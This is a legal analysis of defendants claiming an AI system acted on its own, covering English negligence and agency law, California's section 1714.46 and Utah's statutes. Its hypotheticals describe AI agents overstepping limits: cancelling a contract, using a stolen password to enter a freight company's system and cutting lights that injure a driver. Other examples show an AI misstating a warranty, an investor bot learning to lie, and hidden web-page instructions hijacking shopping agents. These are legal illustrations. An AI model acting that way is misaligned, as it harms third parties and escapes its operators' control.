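# Legal treatment of the claim that an AI system acted on its own

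## The claim and the legal rules it meets

The autonomy claim is a defendant's assertion that an artificial intelligence (AI) system, rather than the defendant, did a harmful act or caused the harm. Defendants can make it in injury lawsuits, contract disputes and criminal prosecutions. No single body of law governs it. Courts mostly answer it with rules they developed for people, companies, animals and machines, though a few legislatures have begun to address it explicitly.

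The claim matters more as businesses adopt AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal by taking a series of actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, with little human input. These systems are not agents in the legal sense. In law, an agent is a person who acts for another, the principal, and has the power to bind the principal or make the principal liable.

Suppose a catering wholesaler subscribes to an AI agent, and on a Friday evening its finance manager gives the agent one instruction, to cut costs. By Monday the agent has sent a packaging supplier a notice canceling a two-year contract. It has wrongly told a customer with a broken freezer that the warranty had expired, and the customer has paid for the repair. It has also used a password from an old email to enter a freight company's internal pricing system, which the wholesaler had no permission to use. The supplier and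 the customer sue, a prosecutor looks into the intrusion, and the wholesaler tells all of them that the AI acted on its own.

That answer can mean four things. It can mean that the AI was the real cause of the loss, which is an argument about causation. It can mean that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which concerns foreseeability and breach in negligence. When the wholesaler says it to the supplier, it probably means that nobody at the firm agreed to cancel, which raises the contract rules on consent and authority. To the prosecutor, it means that nobody intended the intrusion, so the mental element that a crime requires (intention, knowledge, recklessness or negligence) is missing. One of these can be true while the others are false. For example, a firm can foresee an intrusion without intending it, or be bound by a contract even though it foresaw nothing.

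Others besides the wholesaler could also be defendants. The wholesaler is the deployer, the business that put the system to work. Its manager was the user who set the task, and another company, the developer, built the system. Any of them may make the autonomy claim or blame the others.

### Cause and foresight

Courts have so far decided few cases on harm done by AI, but two English texts examine the rules in detail. The Law Commission, the public body that reviews the law of England and Wales, published the discussion paper *AI and the Law* in 2025. The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics under the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published the final version of *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales* on July 7, 2026. The Taskforce's text covers only harms that nobody inflicted deliberately. It binds no court, though lawyers at the firm Pinsent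 Masons expect it to be influential, according to the firm's *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems*.

A plaintiff in negligence must first prove factual causation, meaning that the harm would not have happened but for the defendant's carelessness. The opacity of AI systems helps defendants because it makes this harder to prove. The customer with the freezer can easily show that the agent gave her the wrong date, but if no expert can explain why it did, she will struggle to show that better testing would have prevented the error. English courts partly remedy this problem where the defendant's own breach of duty created the gap in the evidence. They then read the claimant's evidence generously and the defendant's critically. *You could be liable for not using AI* (Mandagere, 2026) gives the Taskforce's example of a developer who should have recorded certain inputs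 but did not.

The plaintiff must then show that the link is close enough to hold the defendant responsible. The defendant can respond by pleading a superseding cause (English lawyers call it an intervening cause), which is a later event so independent and unexpected that the law stops tracing the harm back to the defendant. The Taskforce used two analogies. The first, for people who misuse an AI system, is a knife manufacturer. The manufacturer presumably knows that some people will misuse its knives, but a criminal's independent decision will generally break the chain of causation, according to Freshfields' *UKJT legal statement on liability for AI harms* (2026). The second, for the system's own acts, is a child, whose limited autonomy usually does not break the chain, even when the child acts deliberately. For example, an adult who leaves a small child alone with matches may be liable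 for the fire.

The comparison with a child weakens the autonomy claim, but it is somewhat imprecise, since most adults can roughly predict what a small child will do with matches, and an AI's acts may be less predictable. The Taskforce allowed for this. It thought a developer or deployer "highly likely" to be liable for an AI's autonomous acts, "unless acts of the kind in question were unforeseeable". It added that much would depend on what the system can do and on how closely someone supervised it or should have. Lawyers for injured people had wanted more certainty. The Association of Personal Injury Lawyers' *Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026), a reply to the draft, warned against treating an AI's learning of new behavior as an intervening act, because this would leave a "justice gap" in which victims have nobody to sue.

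Much depends on how broadly the words "of the kind" are read. Few people would have predicted the wholesaler's intrusion if it is described as "an AI agent used a password from an old email to read a freight company's price list", but it sounds almost routine if it is described as "an AI agent with access to the firm's email went somewhere it shouldn't". Foreseeability in negligence tends to be judged on the broader description, because the test is whether a reasonable person would have expected harm of this general kind.

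The Law Commission gives the example of a household cleaning robot that was designed to recognize people and avoid hurting them, and that never hurt anyone in an enormous number of tests. In one home it injures an infant, and nobody can find out why. It may have mistaken the infant for rubbish, or calculated that the home would stay cleaner if it stopped the infant from dirtying it. The makers could argue that they had no way to foresee this. But in negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and nobody need have foreseen exactly how the injury would happen. The risk here is that a robot moving around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant. On this reasoning, almost any accident with an unpredictable system is foreseeable. The Law Commission notes the oddity that, with AI, "unexpected outcomes are expected".

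The makers of the robot may still win, because the plaintiff must also prove breach, meaning that the makers took less care than a reasonable person would have taken. Mandagere adds that a negligence claim may fail where a reasonable programmer would have found the manner of failure difficult to predict. Mandagere's point fits with the Commission's view if it is read as a point about breach, because nobody can reasonably guard against a failure that nobody could imagine. A careful defendant therefore probably does better to present evidence of its testing than to argue that the machine acted independently. The wholesaler has little testing to cite, and it set an open-ended goal and left no one to watch over the weekend.

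### Consent and intention

The supplier does not need to prove that anyone was careless. Its case depends on whether the cancellation was the wholesaler's act.

If a human buyer had sent the notice, a court would ask about the buyer's authority. Open Casebook's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* reproduces the American rules from the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of the common law that the American Law Institute published in 2006. An agent has actual authority when the agent reasonably believes, based on what the principal has said or done, that the principal wants the act done. This covers many acts that the principal never specified. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, imagine a boss who tells an assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning and then picks up the phone. The assistant sends it by a $150 courier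 when the post would have cost $75. The assistant's authority to do so depends on what the assistant could reasonably believe the boss wanted.

Apparent authority protects outsiders even when an agent has ignored instructions. It exists when an outsider reasonably believes that the agent has authority and that belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* describes a 1917 case in which Thomas Edison's record company hired singers for recitals. The company had told its representative to offer only fees that depended on each recital's revenue, but he promised the usual unconditional fee. The court held the company to his promise because the singers had no reason to suspect a limit unheard of in their trade.

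The argument that "nobody agreed to it" is therefore weak even with a human intermediary. With software, the wholesaler cannot make the usual argument that an agent exceeded its authority, because under the Restatement a computer program has no authority to exceed. That leaves attribution, the rule that decides whose act, statement or consent a machine's output counts as.

The claim that an AI system acted on its own has the most force in criminal law. Most serious crimes require a mental element, and the prosecutor must show that a person or a company had it. The main US hacking statute, for instance, requires intentional or knowing access, and what the AI system "knew" about a password cannot meet that requirement.

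The Law Commission gives the example of a company whose AI system handles all its messages to investors, with no human check. The system has learned that false statements bring in more money, so it makes them. Section 89 of the UK's Financial Services Act 2012 makes it a crime to induce investment by statements that the speaker knows to be false or makes recklessly. It would be hard to show that the company knew of statements no employee had seen. The company would be reckless only if it knew of the risk of false statements and unreasonably took it, and a company that had developed and tested the system well might have thought the risk remote. Proof against a company is harder still because the prosecutor must generally show that a person whose mind counts as the company's had the guilty state of mind. Investors could therefore lose money to false statements without anyone having committed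 a crime. The argument that the system acted on its own should be weaker after one such episode, though, because managers who leave the system running can no longer easily deny that they knew of the risk.

Deceit, the civil wrong of lying to someone, raises much the same problem. In the Taskforce's view, a chatbot's false statement is deceit only if the developer or user intended the falsehood, or was reckless about the truth, and also intended someone to believe it. The customer with the freezer would do better to sue for negligence. Freshfields explain that the carelessness she needs to prove may lie in the human decisions about how to design, test and deploy the system.

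### Denying an element and raising a defense

When the wholesaler says it could not foresee the error or did not intend the intrusion, it is denying something the other side has to prove. In a civil case, the plaintiff loses if the evidence is evenly balanced, and in a criminal case a reasonable doubt is enough for the wholesaler to be acquitted.

An affirmative defense, by contrast, is a reason for escaping liability that the defendant must raise and prove. It works even if the plaintiff has proved every element of the case. For example, a defendant may show that the plaintiff sued too late or signed away the right to sue. If the evidence on such a point is evenly balanced, the defendant loses on that point.

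A defendant who says "the AI did it on its own" is nearly always denying causation, foreseeability, consent or intent, and hardly ever raising an affirmative defense. No general doctrine excuses a defendant whose carelessness foreseeably caused an injury just because the machine was autonomous. A law that abolishes the "defense" of autonomy may therefore abolish something that scarcely existed, and leave defendants free to offer the same facts as evidence that they could not have foreseen the harm. California's statute barring the claim in civil cases raises this drafting problem.

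### Liability without carelessness

Strict liability makes a defendant pay for harm without any proof of carelessness. It traditionally applies to activities such as blasting and keeping wild animals. The plaintiff must still prove causation, but evidence of careful testing is not a defense.

Product liability makes manufacturers and sellers liable for injuries caused by defective products. In American law, a product may be defective because of a manufacturing error in one item, an unsafe design or inadequate warnings. Foreseeability often matters in design and warning cases, where courts consider which risks the maker could have known about and reduced. Plaintiffs suing over AI may also have to persuade the court that software is a product. In England, strict liability under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 is likely to cover AI mainly where it is part of a physical product. Otherwise, if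 nobody is at fault, the victim bears the loss, or in the Taskforce's words, "the risk of harm lies where it falls". The Law Commission is reviewing the strict liability regime.

Vicarious liability is one person's liability for another's wrong, such as an employer's liability for a wrong committed by an employee. According to Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026), the Taskforce refused to extend it to an AI's own acts because it requires a legal person who committed a wrong, and an AI is not a legal person. An employer is still liable for an employee who uses AI carelessly. Some duties are also non-delegable, including a hospital's duty to treat its patients safely, so a hospital that relies on a faulty diagnostic tool is likely to be liable even if using the tool was reasonable.

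Outside those duties, the wholesaler can, oddly, be harder to hold liable for software's mistake than for a clerk's. If a clerk had carelessly given the customer the wrong date, the wholesaler would pay, however well it had chosen and trained the clerk. When software gives the same wrong date, an English customer has to show that a human was careless. The AI's lack of legal personality, which should defeat the autonomy claim, therefore helps the wholesaler here. But it also deprives the wholesaler of the defense that an employee was on a "frolic", a private detour outside the job. DeMott does not allow software users that defense. In her view, a program that malfunctions in ways nobody anticipated has the same consequences for its user under agency law as a faulty fax machine.

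Comparative fault divides responsibility for a loss among several parties by percentage. A jury might put 70% on the wholesaler, 20% on the developer and 10% on a customer who had the correct warranty date on hand. In England, contributory negligence similarly reduces a careless claimant's damages. The Taskforce's example is a driver who follows an AI-planned route despite knowing it leads past serious and avoidable hazards.

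### Why the AI cannot be the defendant

The supplier could not sue the AI system, even if the system did act on its own. Only a legal person can sue, be sued or face prosecution, and neither English nor American law treats an AI system as one.

Powell's *Autonomous Systems as Legal Agents* quotes comment e to section 1.04 of the Restatement, under which computer programs cannot act as principals or agents and are "instrumentalities of the persons who use them". The same comment classes animals and inanimate objects as instrumentalities, and its notes cite a case that treated a dog as a dangerous weapon in an armed robbery. But the comment qualifies its statement about programs with the words "at present", which Powell emphasizes. He argues that the drafters had in mind automated programs that follow fixed instructions, whereas newer autonomous systems cope with events that nobody planned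 for and deserve recognition as persons. He also offers an indirect route, devised by the law professor Shawn Bayern, in which an AI system controls a limited liability company that has no human members. State legislatures could close that route by amending their company statutes.

Desai and Riedl, by contrast, argue that AI agents are "fundamentally software" and that developers can limit what software does through its design, for example through the interfaces that connect it to other systems. They consider agency law useful as a list of harms that engineers should prevent, but poorly suited as a set of rules for the software itself.

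The Law Commission treats legal personality for AI systems as a "perhaps radical" option and makes no recommendation. Legal systems have given personality to companies, to temples in India and to a river in New Zealand, so nothing in principle rules it out for software. Personality might fill gaps in which no human or company is liable, encourage innovation by separating developers from liability, and even give AI systems themselves a reason to behave safely. However, the Law Commission warns that developers could use AI systems as "liability shields", and that letting an AI hold the money needed to pay a claim would be complicated. The European Parliament raised the idea for robots in 2017, and a group of experts replied in an open letter that it was ethically and legally inappropriate.

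Making an AI system a legal person could fill a gap in liability or shield others from it, depending on whether the system has money to meet claims. If the wholesaler's agent were a legal person with no money, the supplier could win in court and collect nothing, while the wholesaler would have a full defence in saying that the agent acted on its own. Lawmakers could require insurance or a minimum fund, much as company law attaches conditions to limited liability. They would also have to decide which systems qualify, how to punish one that commits a crime and what standard of care to hold it to. The Commission asks whether a reasonable human professional is the right comparison for a system that may do some parts of the job better than the professional and others worse.

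## California's bar on the claim in civil cases

California *Civil Code section 1714.46*, in force since January 1, 2026, limits the defenses available to a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that is "alleged to have caused a harm to the plaintiff". Under subdivision (b), it "shall not be a defense" that the AI "autonomously caused the harm", and the defendant "may not assert" it. Under subdivision (c), the defendant may still present "any other affirmative defense, including evidence relevant to causation or foreseeability", as well as evidence that someone else was at fault. The European Parliament proposed a similar bar in 2020, and Utah enacted a differently worded one in 2024.

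The two subdivisions are hard to reconcile. A company that says nobody could have predicted what its AI agent did is making the autonomy claim, but it is also offering evidence on foreseeability. The section's practical effect depends largely on how courts treat arguments that do both.

### What the words cover

The definition of artificial intelligence in subdivision (a) covers any engineered or machine-based system that varies in its level of autonomy and can infer from its input how to generate outputs affecting the physical or virtual world. Legislators took the definition from a 2024 act. The definition sets no minimum level of autonomy, so a plaintiff does not have to show that the system was an agent, or even that it was sophisticated. *AB 316* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a May 2025 hearing, counts search engines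 and social media algorithms as artificial intelligence, along with the most advanced models. A thermostat that turns on the heating at a fixed temperature is probably outside the definition, because it infers nothing.

The list of defendants is nearly as broad. As introduced, the California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) named only those who "developed or used" AI. An amendment in April 2025 added "modified", which matters for companies that further train someone else's model on their own data. Lawyers at Baker Botts read the three verbs as covering the whole supply chain, including a business that deploys a system it bought and has little idea how it works. But a shop that sells a boxed cleaning robot has arguably done none of the three, so it might still be free to claim that the robot acted on its own. This looks like an oversight, because California's strict product liability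 extends to retailers.

The words "alleged to have caused" mean that the bar applies once the plaintiff alleges that the AI caused the harm, even before the plaintiff has proved it. The defendant can still deny the allegation. For example, a hospital accused of missing a tumor because of its AI scanner could show that a radiologist had read the scan without the AI's help.

The section does not define "harm", and the Privacy Committee's staff took the bill to apply to any civil action. The section's effect on contract disputes is less clear. The packaging supplier whose contract the wholesaler's agent canceled could say that an AI had harmed it, but the wholesaler's defense concerns consent rather than the cause of the harm, so the rules of attribution would probably still decide the case.

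The phrase "it shall not be a defense" means a judge must give the autonomy claim no legal effect. The phrase "may not assert" appears to go further. A plaintiff could cite it in asking the judge to strike the claim from the defendant's written answer and to stop the defendant's lawyer from making it to the jury. This could matter a lot at trial because some jurors might find "the machine decided" persuasive even if it has no legal effect.

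Subdivision (c) is clumsily drafted. It refers to evidence of causation and foreseeability in a provision about affirmative defenses, but evidence is not a defense, and the plaintiff usually has to prove both elements. The part on comparative fault is easier to apply. It preserves evidence about the fault of any other "person or entity", which would include a supplier, a customer or the plaintiff. Since an AI system is not a legal person, a jury presumably could not assign it 30% of the responsibility and reduce the company's share by that amount.

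### How the bill acquired its exceptions

Maggy Krell, a Democratic assemblywoman from Sacramento, introduced Assembly Bill 316 in January 2025. Two outside groups sponsored it, the Children's Advocacy Institute at the University of San Diego School of Law and the Organization for Social Media Safety. Both worried about chatbots and social media harming children and did not want to wait for the courts to settle who was responsible. The Institute pointed out that courts had taken 25 years to hold Amazon's marketplace to the same product liability rules as a corner store.

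The bill's first version had no subdivision (c), and technology companies' lobbyists attacked it as too broad. TechNet, a network of technology executives, argued that it would remove "key arguments regarding foreseeability, design diligence, and user error" and so risk imposing strict liability. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that the bill restricted what defendants could say without addressing the hard question of when plaintiffs should be able to sue. The Privacy Committee's staff replied that the bill "does not alter the basis for liability" and that its opponents had not explained why a defendant should be able to escape liability by blaming a tool.

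By June the objection had become narrower and stronger. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce now accepted the bill's purpose, but feared that a court might read it to exclude any evidence about an AI system, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or the comparative fault of others. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) answered that plaintiffs would still have to prove every element and that defendants could still present evidence in rebuttal, but the bill's text did not state this. On September 2 the Senate added subdivision (c), which uses the same three terms as the opponents' letter.

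The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor in its *Request for Signature* (2025) that the amendment to AB 316 had ended the opposition, and described the bill as "clarifying what even the opposition agrees should be the law". The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025), dated September 3, still listed TechNet and the Chamber of Commerce as opponents. But the office had last checked its list on the day of the amendment, so the two groups may not have had time to withdraw their opposition.

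The bill drew almost no opposing votes, even before it was amended. According to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025), the Assembly passed the earlier version 70 to 1 in May. The Senate approved the amended bill 38 to 0 on September 8, the Assembly agreed to the amendments 78 to 0 the next day, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on October 13.

### When nobody could have expected what the agent did

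Suppose the catering wholesaler is in California and its agent, still trying to cut costs, finds the login for the building's lighting system in an old email. The agent turns off the loading dock lights to save electricity, and a delivery driver falls and breaks her hip. The wholesaler admits it was careless to leave the agent unsupervised all weekend. But it argues that the agent's act was a superseding cause, because the danger of leaving it unsupervised was bad purchases and wrong emails, and nobody could have expected it to touch the lights. Subdivision (b) might bar that argument, or subdivision (c) might protect it.

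On a narrow reading of the bar, the wholesaler loses only the argument that it is not responsible because the agent made the decision itself. Its lawyer could still have an expert testify that agents of this kind had never gone looking for passwords, and could ask the jury to find the injury unforeseeable. The words of subdivision (c) support this reading, and so does the Senate's reason for adding them, which was to meet a complaint about lost evidence. Baker Botts' lawyers also think a plaintiff must still show that the harm was a foreseeable consequence of the defendant's conduct. The reading also fits the Institute's comparison, in its letter, to a negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who cannot shift the blame to the dog. An owner sued for negligence can usually still show that the dog had always been gentle.

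The broad reading relies on the definition of a superseding cause as an independent event, which makes "the AI was a superseding cause" nearly the same statement as "the AI autonomously caused the harm." Subdivision (c) preserves any *other* affirmative defense, which cannot include the one that subdivision (b) abolishes. On this reading, the wholesaler could still argue that a person had intervened, such as a hacker who took control of the agent. It could also use evidence of unpredictability to dispute that it had been careless. Once it had admitted carelessness, though, it could not use the agent's own act to break the causal link to the driver's injury.

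The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025) gives the broad reading some support. In it, the Assembly's staff cite the Restatement's rule on intervening causes and warn that defendants might argue that an AI "acted unforeseeably, a contention this bill seeks to foreclose". The staff wrote the document after the Senate had added subdivision (c), but they seem to have copied the passage from an earlier analysis without revising it, which makes it weaker evidence about the final text. The same sentence is in the Assembly Judiciary Committee's analysis of March 25, which predates subdivision (c) and is reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025).

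A court would probably prefer the narrow reading, because the statute expressly allows evidence of foreseeability. But a competent lawyer could then restore most of the barred argument by changing "the agent acted on its own" to "the agent acted in a way that nobody could have predicted". The bar would still exclude any argument that the AI is a separate legal actor, and it would keep a jury from assigning a share of the fault to software.

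The choice between the readings may matter less to the driver than it appears. Since only the general kind of harm need be foreseeable, a jury could well find it foreseeable that an agent with access to the firm's email and orders to save money might switch off something people needed. The expert's testimony that no agent had done exactly this before would then not help the wholesaler much. The broad reading would decide the case only if the jury thought the injury was outside what a reasonable person would expect.

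Strict product liability raises a slightly different problem because the defendant's care is not at issue. The Judiciary Committee's staff thought a manufacturer might argue that the AI's independent actions, rather than a defect, had caused the harm. If a robot lawn mower learns to take a shortcut across the pavement and hits a pedestrian, subdivision (b) seems to stop the maker from treating the mower's learning as a separate cause. The pedestrian must still prove a defect, but a tendency to learn dangerous shortcuts may count as one.

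### Whether the section changed the law

If courts would have rejected the autonomy claim anyway, the section mostly restates existing law. Baker Botts' lawyers write that it eliminated a defense that "some AI developers have attempted to assert", but their only example is Air Canada, which is not an AI developer. The airline suggested to a Canadian tribunal in 2024 that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions, and lost. The Assembly Judiciary Committee's staff looked for American cases in early 2025 and found none. Character.AI, a chatbot company sued over a teenager's suicide, had not blamed its chatbot's autonomy but had argued, the staff noted, that it provided a service and not a product.

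The Institute also gave the governor an example from outside the courts. In reply to a researcher's complaint, a company called Glimpse AI had declined to moderate its chatbot's talk of suicide, saying that this would censor the AI's "language and thoughts". That argument is closer to a claim about free speech than to a defense in a lawsuit.

So the legislature had little to abolish. The Privacy Committee's staff called the claim "a theoretical defense" that would probably fail, and quoted ChatGPT in a footnote saying the same. Even Baker Botts' lawyers say the defense was "always legally questionable". The Assembly's staff were less consistent. In the concurrence analysis, they described the defense as one that courts "currently weigh" case by case, but wrote a page later that nobody had legally tested it.

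Staff of the California Senate Committee on Appropriations also expected the bill to make a difference. In *AB 316* (2025), they warned that removing a defense "may increase the likelihood of success for plaintiffs" and encourage people to bring suits they otherwise would not have brought. They put the cost of an eight-hour court day at about $10,500 and thought the total could reach hundreds of thousands of dollars. The Institute instead predicted fewer motions and appeals, and earlier settlements. Neither had any data, and the staff analyzed a version of the bill without subdivision (c). The Institute's prediction also assumes that lawyers will not litigate the meaning of the new section instead.

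The committees' main example does not show a change in the law either. In it, a company, XYZ Corp., skips safety tests on navigation software for self-driving cars. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates and hits a pedestrian. The Assembly's staff wrote that under the bill the pedestrian would win if she proved flaws in the design or testing, regardless of the software's "decision" to accelerate. But the staff also described road closures as foreseeable and the company as careless, so she should have won under the old law as well.

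The case is harder if the company ran every recommended test and still could not explain why the car accelerated. The Privacy Committee's staff had something like this in mind when they wrote that the bill "could be impactful" where an AI does something its owner did not want and the act cannot be traced to a human design choice. But in a negligence case, the pedestrian would still have to prove that somebody was careless, and the bar does not help her do that.

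The section will probably matter most in future cases. As AI agents take on longer tasks with less supervision, judges might otherwise have become more willing to treat an agent's act as an independent event, much as they treat an adult's decision. The section makes that harder in California, at least where a plaintiff can prove carelessness or a defect.

### Three defendants

A company's cooking chatbot tells a user that a wild mushroom is safe to eat. He becomes seriously ill and sues the company for negligence and for a defective product. Section 1714.46 bars the company from arguing that the model reached its conclusion on its own. The company can still show how it tested the chatbot on questions about mushrooms and point to a warning that the user ignored. It can also deny that a chatbot's answers are a product. Google made a similar argument in May 2026, when it asked a court to dismiss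 a father's suit over his son's suicide. Mealey's *Product Liability, UCL Claims Unsupported In Chatbot Suit, Google Says* (2026) reports Google's claim that a chatbot's "dynamic outputs" are not suitable targets for product liability. That argument depends partly on nobody at the company having written the words. But it concerns the output's legal category rather than its cause, so section 1714.46 probably does not bar it.

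The second defendant is a pest control firm with four employees. It buys an AI agent to schedule its visits and tell customers when they can go home after a treatment. The agent tells a family to wait two hours when the chemical's label says twelve, and the parents and a child fall ill. The owner cannot use the defense that the software is to blame, even though he did not build it and cannot see how it works. His better arguments are that he checked a sample of the agent's messages, that the vendor had promised accurate safety instructions, and that his technician had left a notice with the correct time on the front door. If none of this is true, his case is weak with or without the new section. LCW's *AB 316* (2025), a law firm's update for its clients, similarly warns employers that they may be liable for discrimination that results from their use of AI.

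The bar also covers private users. For example, a retired man might ask his personal agent to get a refund from a roofer. If the agent posts invented accusations of fraud on several review sites, the roofer could sue the man for defamation. The man has "used" AI, so he may not argue that the agent defamed the roofer on its own. But the roofer would generally have to show that the man was at least careless about the truth, and the man can answer that he never saw the posts and had no reason to expect them. Because that answer concerns his own knowledge and care, he should be able to give it even under the broad reading. His defense would be weaker if he had told the agent to do whatever it took. The Privacy Committee's staff asked how defamation and fraud should work when an AI produces the statement, but left the question open.

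### What the section leaves alone, and its use in court

Section 1714.46 does not create a new right to sue. A plaintiff must still prove carelessness, a defect or whatever else the claim requires. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, conceded that it "does not in any way limit the plaintiff's burden of proof", and said that the state should go further. The section also leaves open whether AI software counts as a product, a question the Judiciary Committee's staff considered a serious obstacle for plaintiffs.

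The bar does not reach criminal cases. LegiScan lists the act's official description as "relating to civil actions", and *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm*, from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, describes it as a bar on "civil defendants". The wholesaler could therefore still tell a prosecutor that nobody at the firm had intended the intrusion.

By early December 2026, no published ruling appears to have cited section 1714.46 and no complaint appears to have relied on it, though filings in trial courts are hard to search. Plaintiffs do not usually cite a rule about defenses when they file a suit, so its absence from complaints means little. The front page of *Michael Lines v. OpenAI* (2026), a complaint in San Francisco, lists seven claims, including defective design, failure to warn and unfair competition, but none under section 1714.46. The section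 is more likely to come up later, when a plaintiff asks a judge to strike part of the defendant's answer or when the lawyers argue about what the jury may hear.

The first test could come from a group of suits against OpenAI over ChatGPT, which a California judge ordered coordinated in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). OpenAI may never make the autonomy claim. If it does, it may also argue that the section does not apply to harm that occurred before 2026, a point the text does not address.

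A federal court might interpret the section before any California appeals court does. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg refused to pause a wrongful death suit alleging that ChatGPT played a role in a man's killing of his mother and himself, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). If the section came up in that suit first, Seeborg would have to predict how California's highest court would read it.

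## Utah's two provisions and bills elsewhere

Twenty months before California, Utah restricted the claim that an AI system acted on its own. Senate Bill 149, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2024), took effect on May 1, 2024. It has one provision on consumer protection and another on crime, both concerning generative AI, the kind that produces new text, sound or images. Under the first, a business accused of violating a consumer protection statute cannot defend itself by showing that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or "was used in furtherance of the violation".

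### A bar for one agency's statutes

The consumer provision has had three section numbers. The Utah Legislature enacted it as section 13-2-12, then repealed that section in May 2025 and put the same bar in section 13-75-102 through its *Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Amendments* (2025). It is now section 13-77-102, part of the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025). A 2026 amendment changed only a cross-reference.

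The 2025 act narrowed the definition of generative AI. The original definition covered any system trained on data that interacted with a person by text, audio or visual communication and gave unscripted, humanlike outputs "with limited or no human oversight". The system must now also be "designed to simulate human conversation with a consumer". A customer service chatbot clearly qualifies. The catering wholesaler's agent may not, because its job was to cut costs and it wrote to a customer only incidentally. If staff approve every message before it goes out, the system probably falls outside both definitions, but then a person made the statement, so there is no autonomy claim to bar.

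Utah's bar is much narrower than a general tort rule because it applies only to statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection administers and enforces. California's section 1714.46 covers negligence and product liability and is not limited to generative AI. The driver who fell on the unlit loading dock could not have used a rule like Utah's in her negligence suit, and the supplier whose contract the agent canceled could not have used one either. A consumer could perhaps use Utah's bar in a private suit under one of the division's statutes, because the wording does not limit who may bring the case.

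Even under those statutes, the bar does not help the state prove a violation. Suppose the wholesaler is in Utah, the customer bought the freezer for her own kitchen, and the agent counts as generative AI. Utah's list of deceptive practices includes false statements about warranties, but only if the supplier makes them "knowingly or intentionally". The wholesaler may not argue that the agent wrote the message, but it can still argue that nobody at the firm knew the message was false, which denies an element of the violation. The division could respond that the statute's general ban on deceptive practices does not mention knowledge. The wholesaler's argument would also weaken once the customer complained, because knowingly failing to honor a warranty is on the list too.

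The bar on blaming an AI system is more useful where a business can break the law without knowing it. For example, a Utah business that uses generative AI in a consumer transaction must disclose this if the customer clearly asks. If the chatbot replies that it is human, the business faces a fine of up to $2,500 and cannot defend itself by blaming the chatbot.

### An offense that nobody requested

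Under the criminal provision, section 76-2-107, a person can be guilty of an offense if the person commits it "with the aid of a generative artificial intelligence" or "intentionally prompts or otherwise causes a generative artificial intelligence to commit the offense". StateScoop's *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024) described the law as covering people who use AI to commit a crime or intentionally prompt it to commit one for them, but left out the difficult phrase "otherwise causes".

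The first part adds little to existing law, because someone who has a chatbot write fraudulent emails and then sends them has committed fraud even without section 76-2-107. The second part matters more for AI agents, because the person may do nothing beyond giving an instruction.

The wholesaler's finance manager prompted the agent intentionally, but only to cut costs. A Utah prosecutor who charged him over the intrusion into the freight company's pricing system would have to argue that the manager "otherwise" caused it, and that "intentionally" applies only to "prompts". On that reading, anyone whose instruction leads an agent to commit a crime satisfies the provision, even if the instruction was innocent.

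The wording mostly favors the manager. An adverb in front of two verbs that share an object usually applies to both, and the word "otherwise" implies that prompting is one way of causing. The prosecutor's reading would also make "intentionally" pointless, since a manager who unintentionally prompted an offense could still be convicted of causing it. A disclosure rule in the same act applied to anyone who "uses, prompts, or otherwise causes" generative AI to interact with a person. That phrase has no adverb, which suggests that legislators added one to the criminal provision for a reason.

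The prosecutor could reply that "otherwise causes" must cover conduct that "prompts" does not. It does so on the manager's reading too, because it would cover a thief who hides instructions in a web page so that other people's shopping agents send him money, or a developer who trains a model to defraud pensioners. Neither has prompted the AI in the ordinary sense, but both intend the offense.

The manager might escape conviction even under the prosecutor's reading. The Utah Code's *Commission of offense with aid of generative artificial intelligence* (2026) is in a part of the criminal code headed "Culpability Generally", so it looks like a rule of attribution and not a new crime. If so, the prosecutor must still prove the mental element of the underlying offense. The manager did not know about the intrusion, so he could not be guilty of an offense that requires knowing access. The choice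 of reading would then matter mainly for offenses that require only recklessness or negligence, or no mental element.

His position is worse if he discovers the intrusion on Saturday and leaves the agent running because the prices are useful. He then knows what the agent is doing and is arguably committing the offense with its aid. But he may not have intentionally caused the offense, because knowing about an act differs from intending it. Utah's legislators drew that distinction in the same session. *S.B. 131* (2024) lets judges treat the "intentional or knowing use" of AI as a reason for a heavier sentence, whereas section 76-2-107 mentions only intention.

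The criminal provision also uses the consumer chapter's definition of generative AI. An agent built to write or attack software may therefore fall outside the provision because it was not designed to chat with consumers. This helps its user little, since ordinary criminal law applies to tools of every kind.

### Declaring that AI is not a person

Other legislators have tried to deal with the autonomy claim by denying AI legal personhood. Idaho in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024 enacted statutes, all still in force, that deny it to AI, animals and inanimate objects. North Dakota changed its general definition of a person, while Utah barred government bodies from granting or recognizing such personhood. None of the three statutes assigns responsibility for harm.

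These statutes do little to weaken the autonomy claim, because a defendant can argue that nobody could have foreseen an agent's act without arguing that the agent is a person. Denying personhood can even help the defendant, as it does with vicarious liability.

The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* goes much further. It would declare AI systems "nonsentient" and bar them from personhood, marriage, owning property and holding corporate office. The ban on corporate office would obstruct Bayern's route to personhood through a company with no human members. The sponsor, Representative Thaddeus Claggett, is a Republican who chairs the Ohio House's technology committee, according to Fox News. He told News From The States that courts should make clear that "it is the human who transgressed, not some machine that somebody hid behind".

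The bill would make "the owner or user who directed or employed the AI" responsible for any "direct or indirect harm" from the system, even if someone had misused it. Developers and manufacturers could be liable for defects, but a user's misuse would not make them liable without proof of negligence or a design defect.

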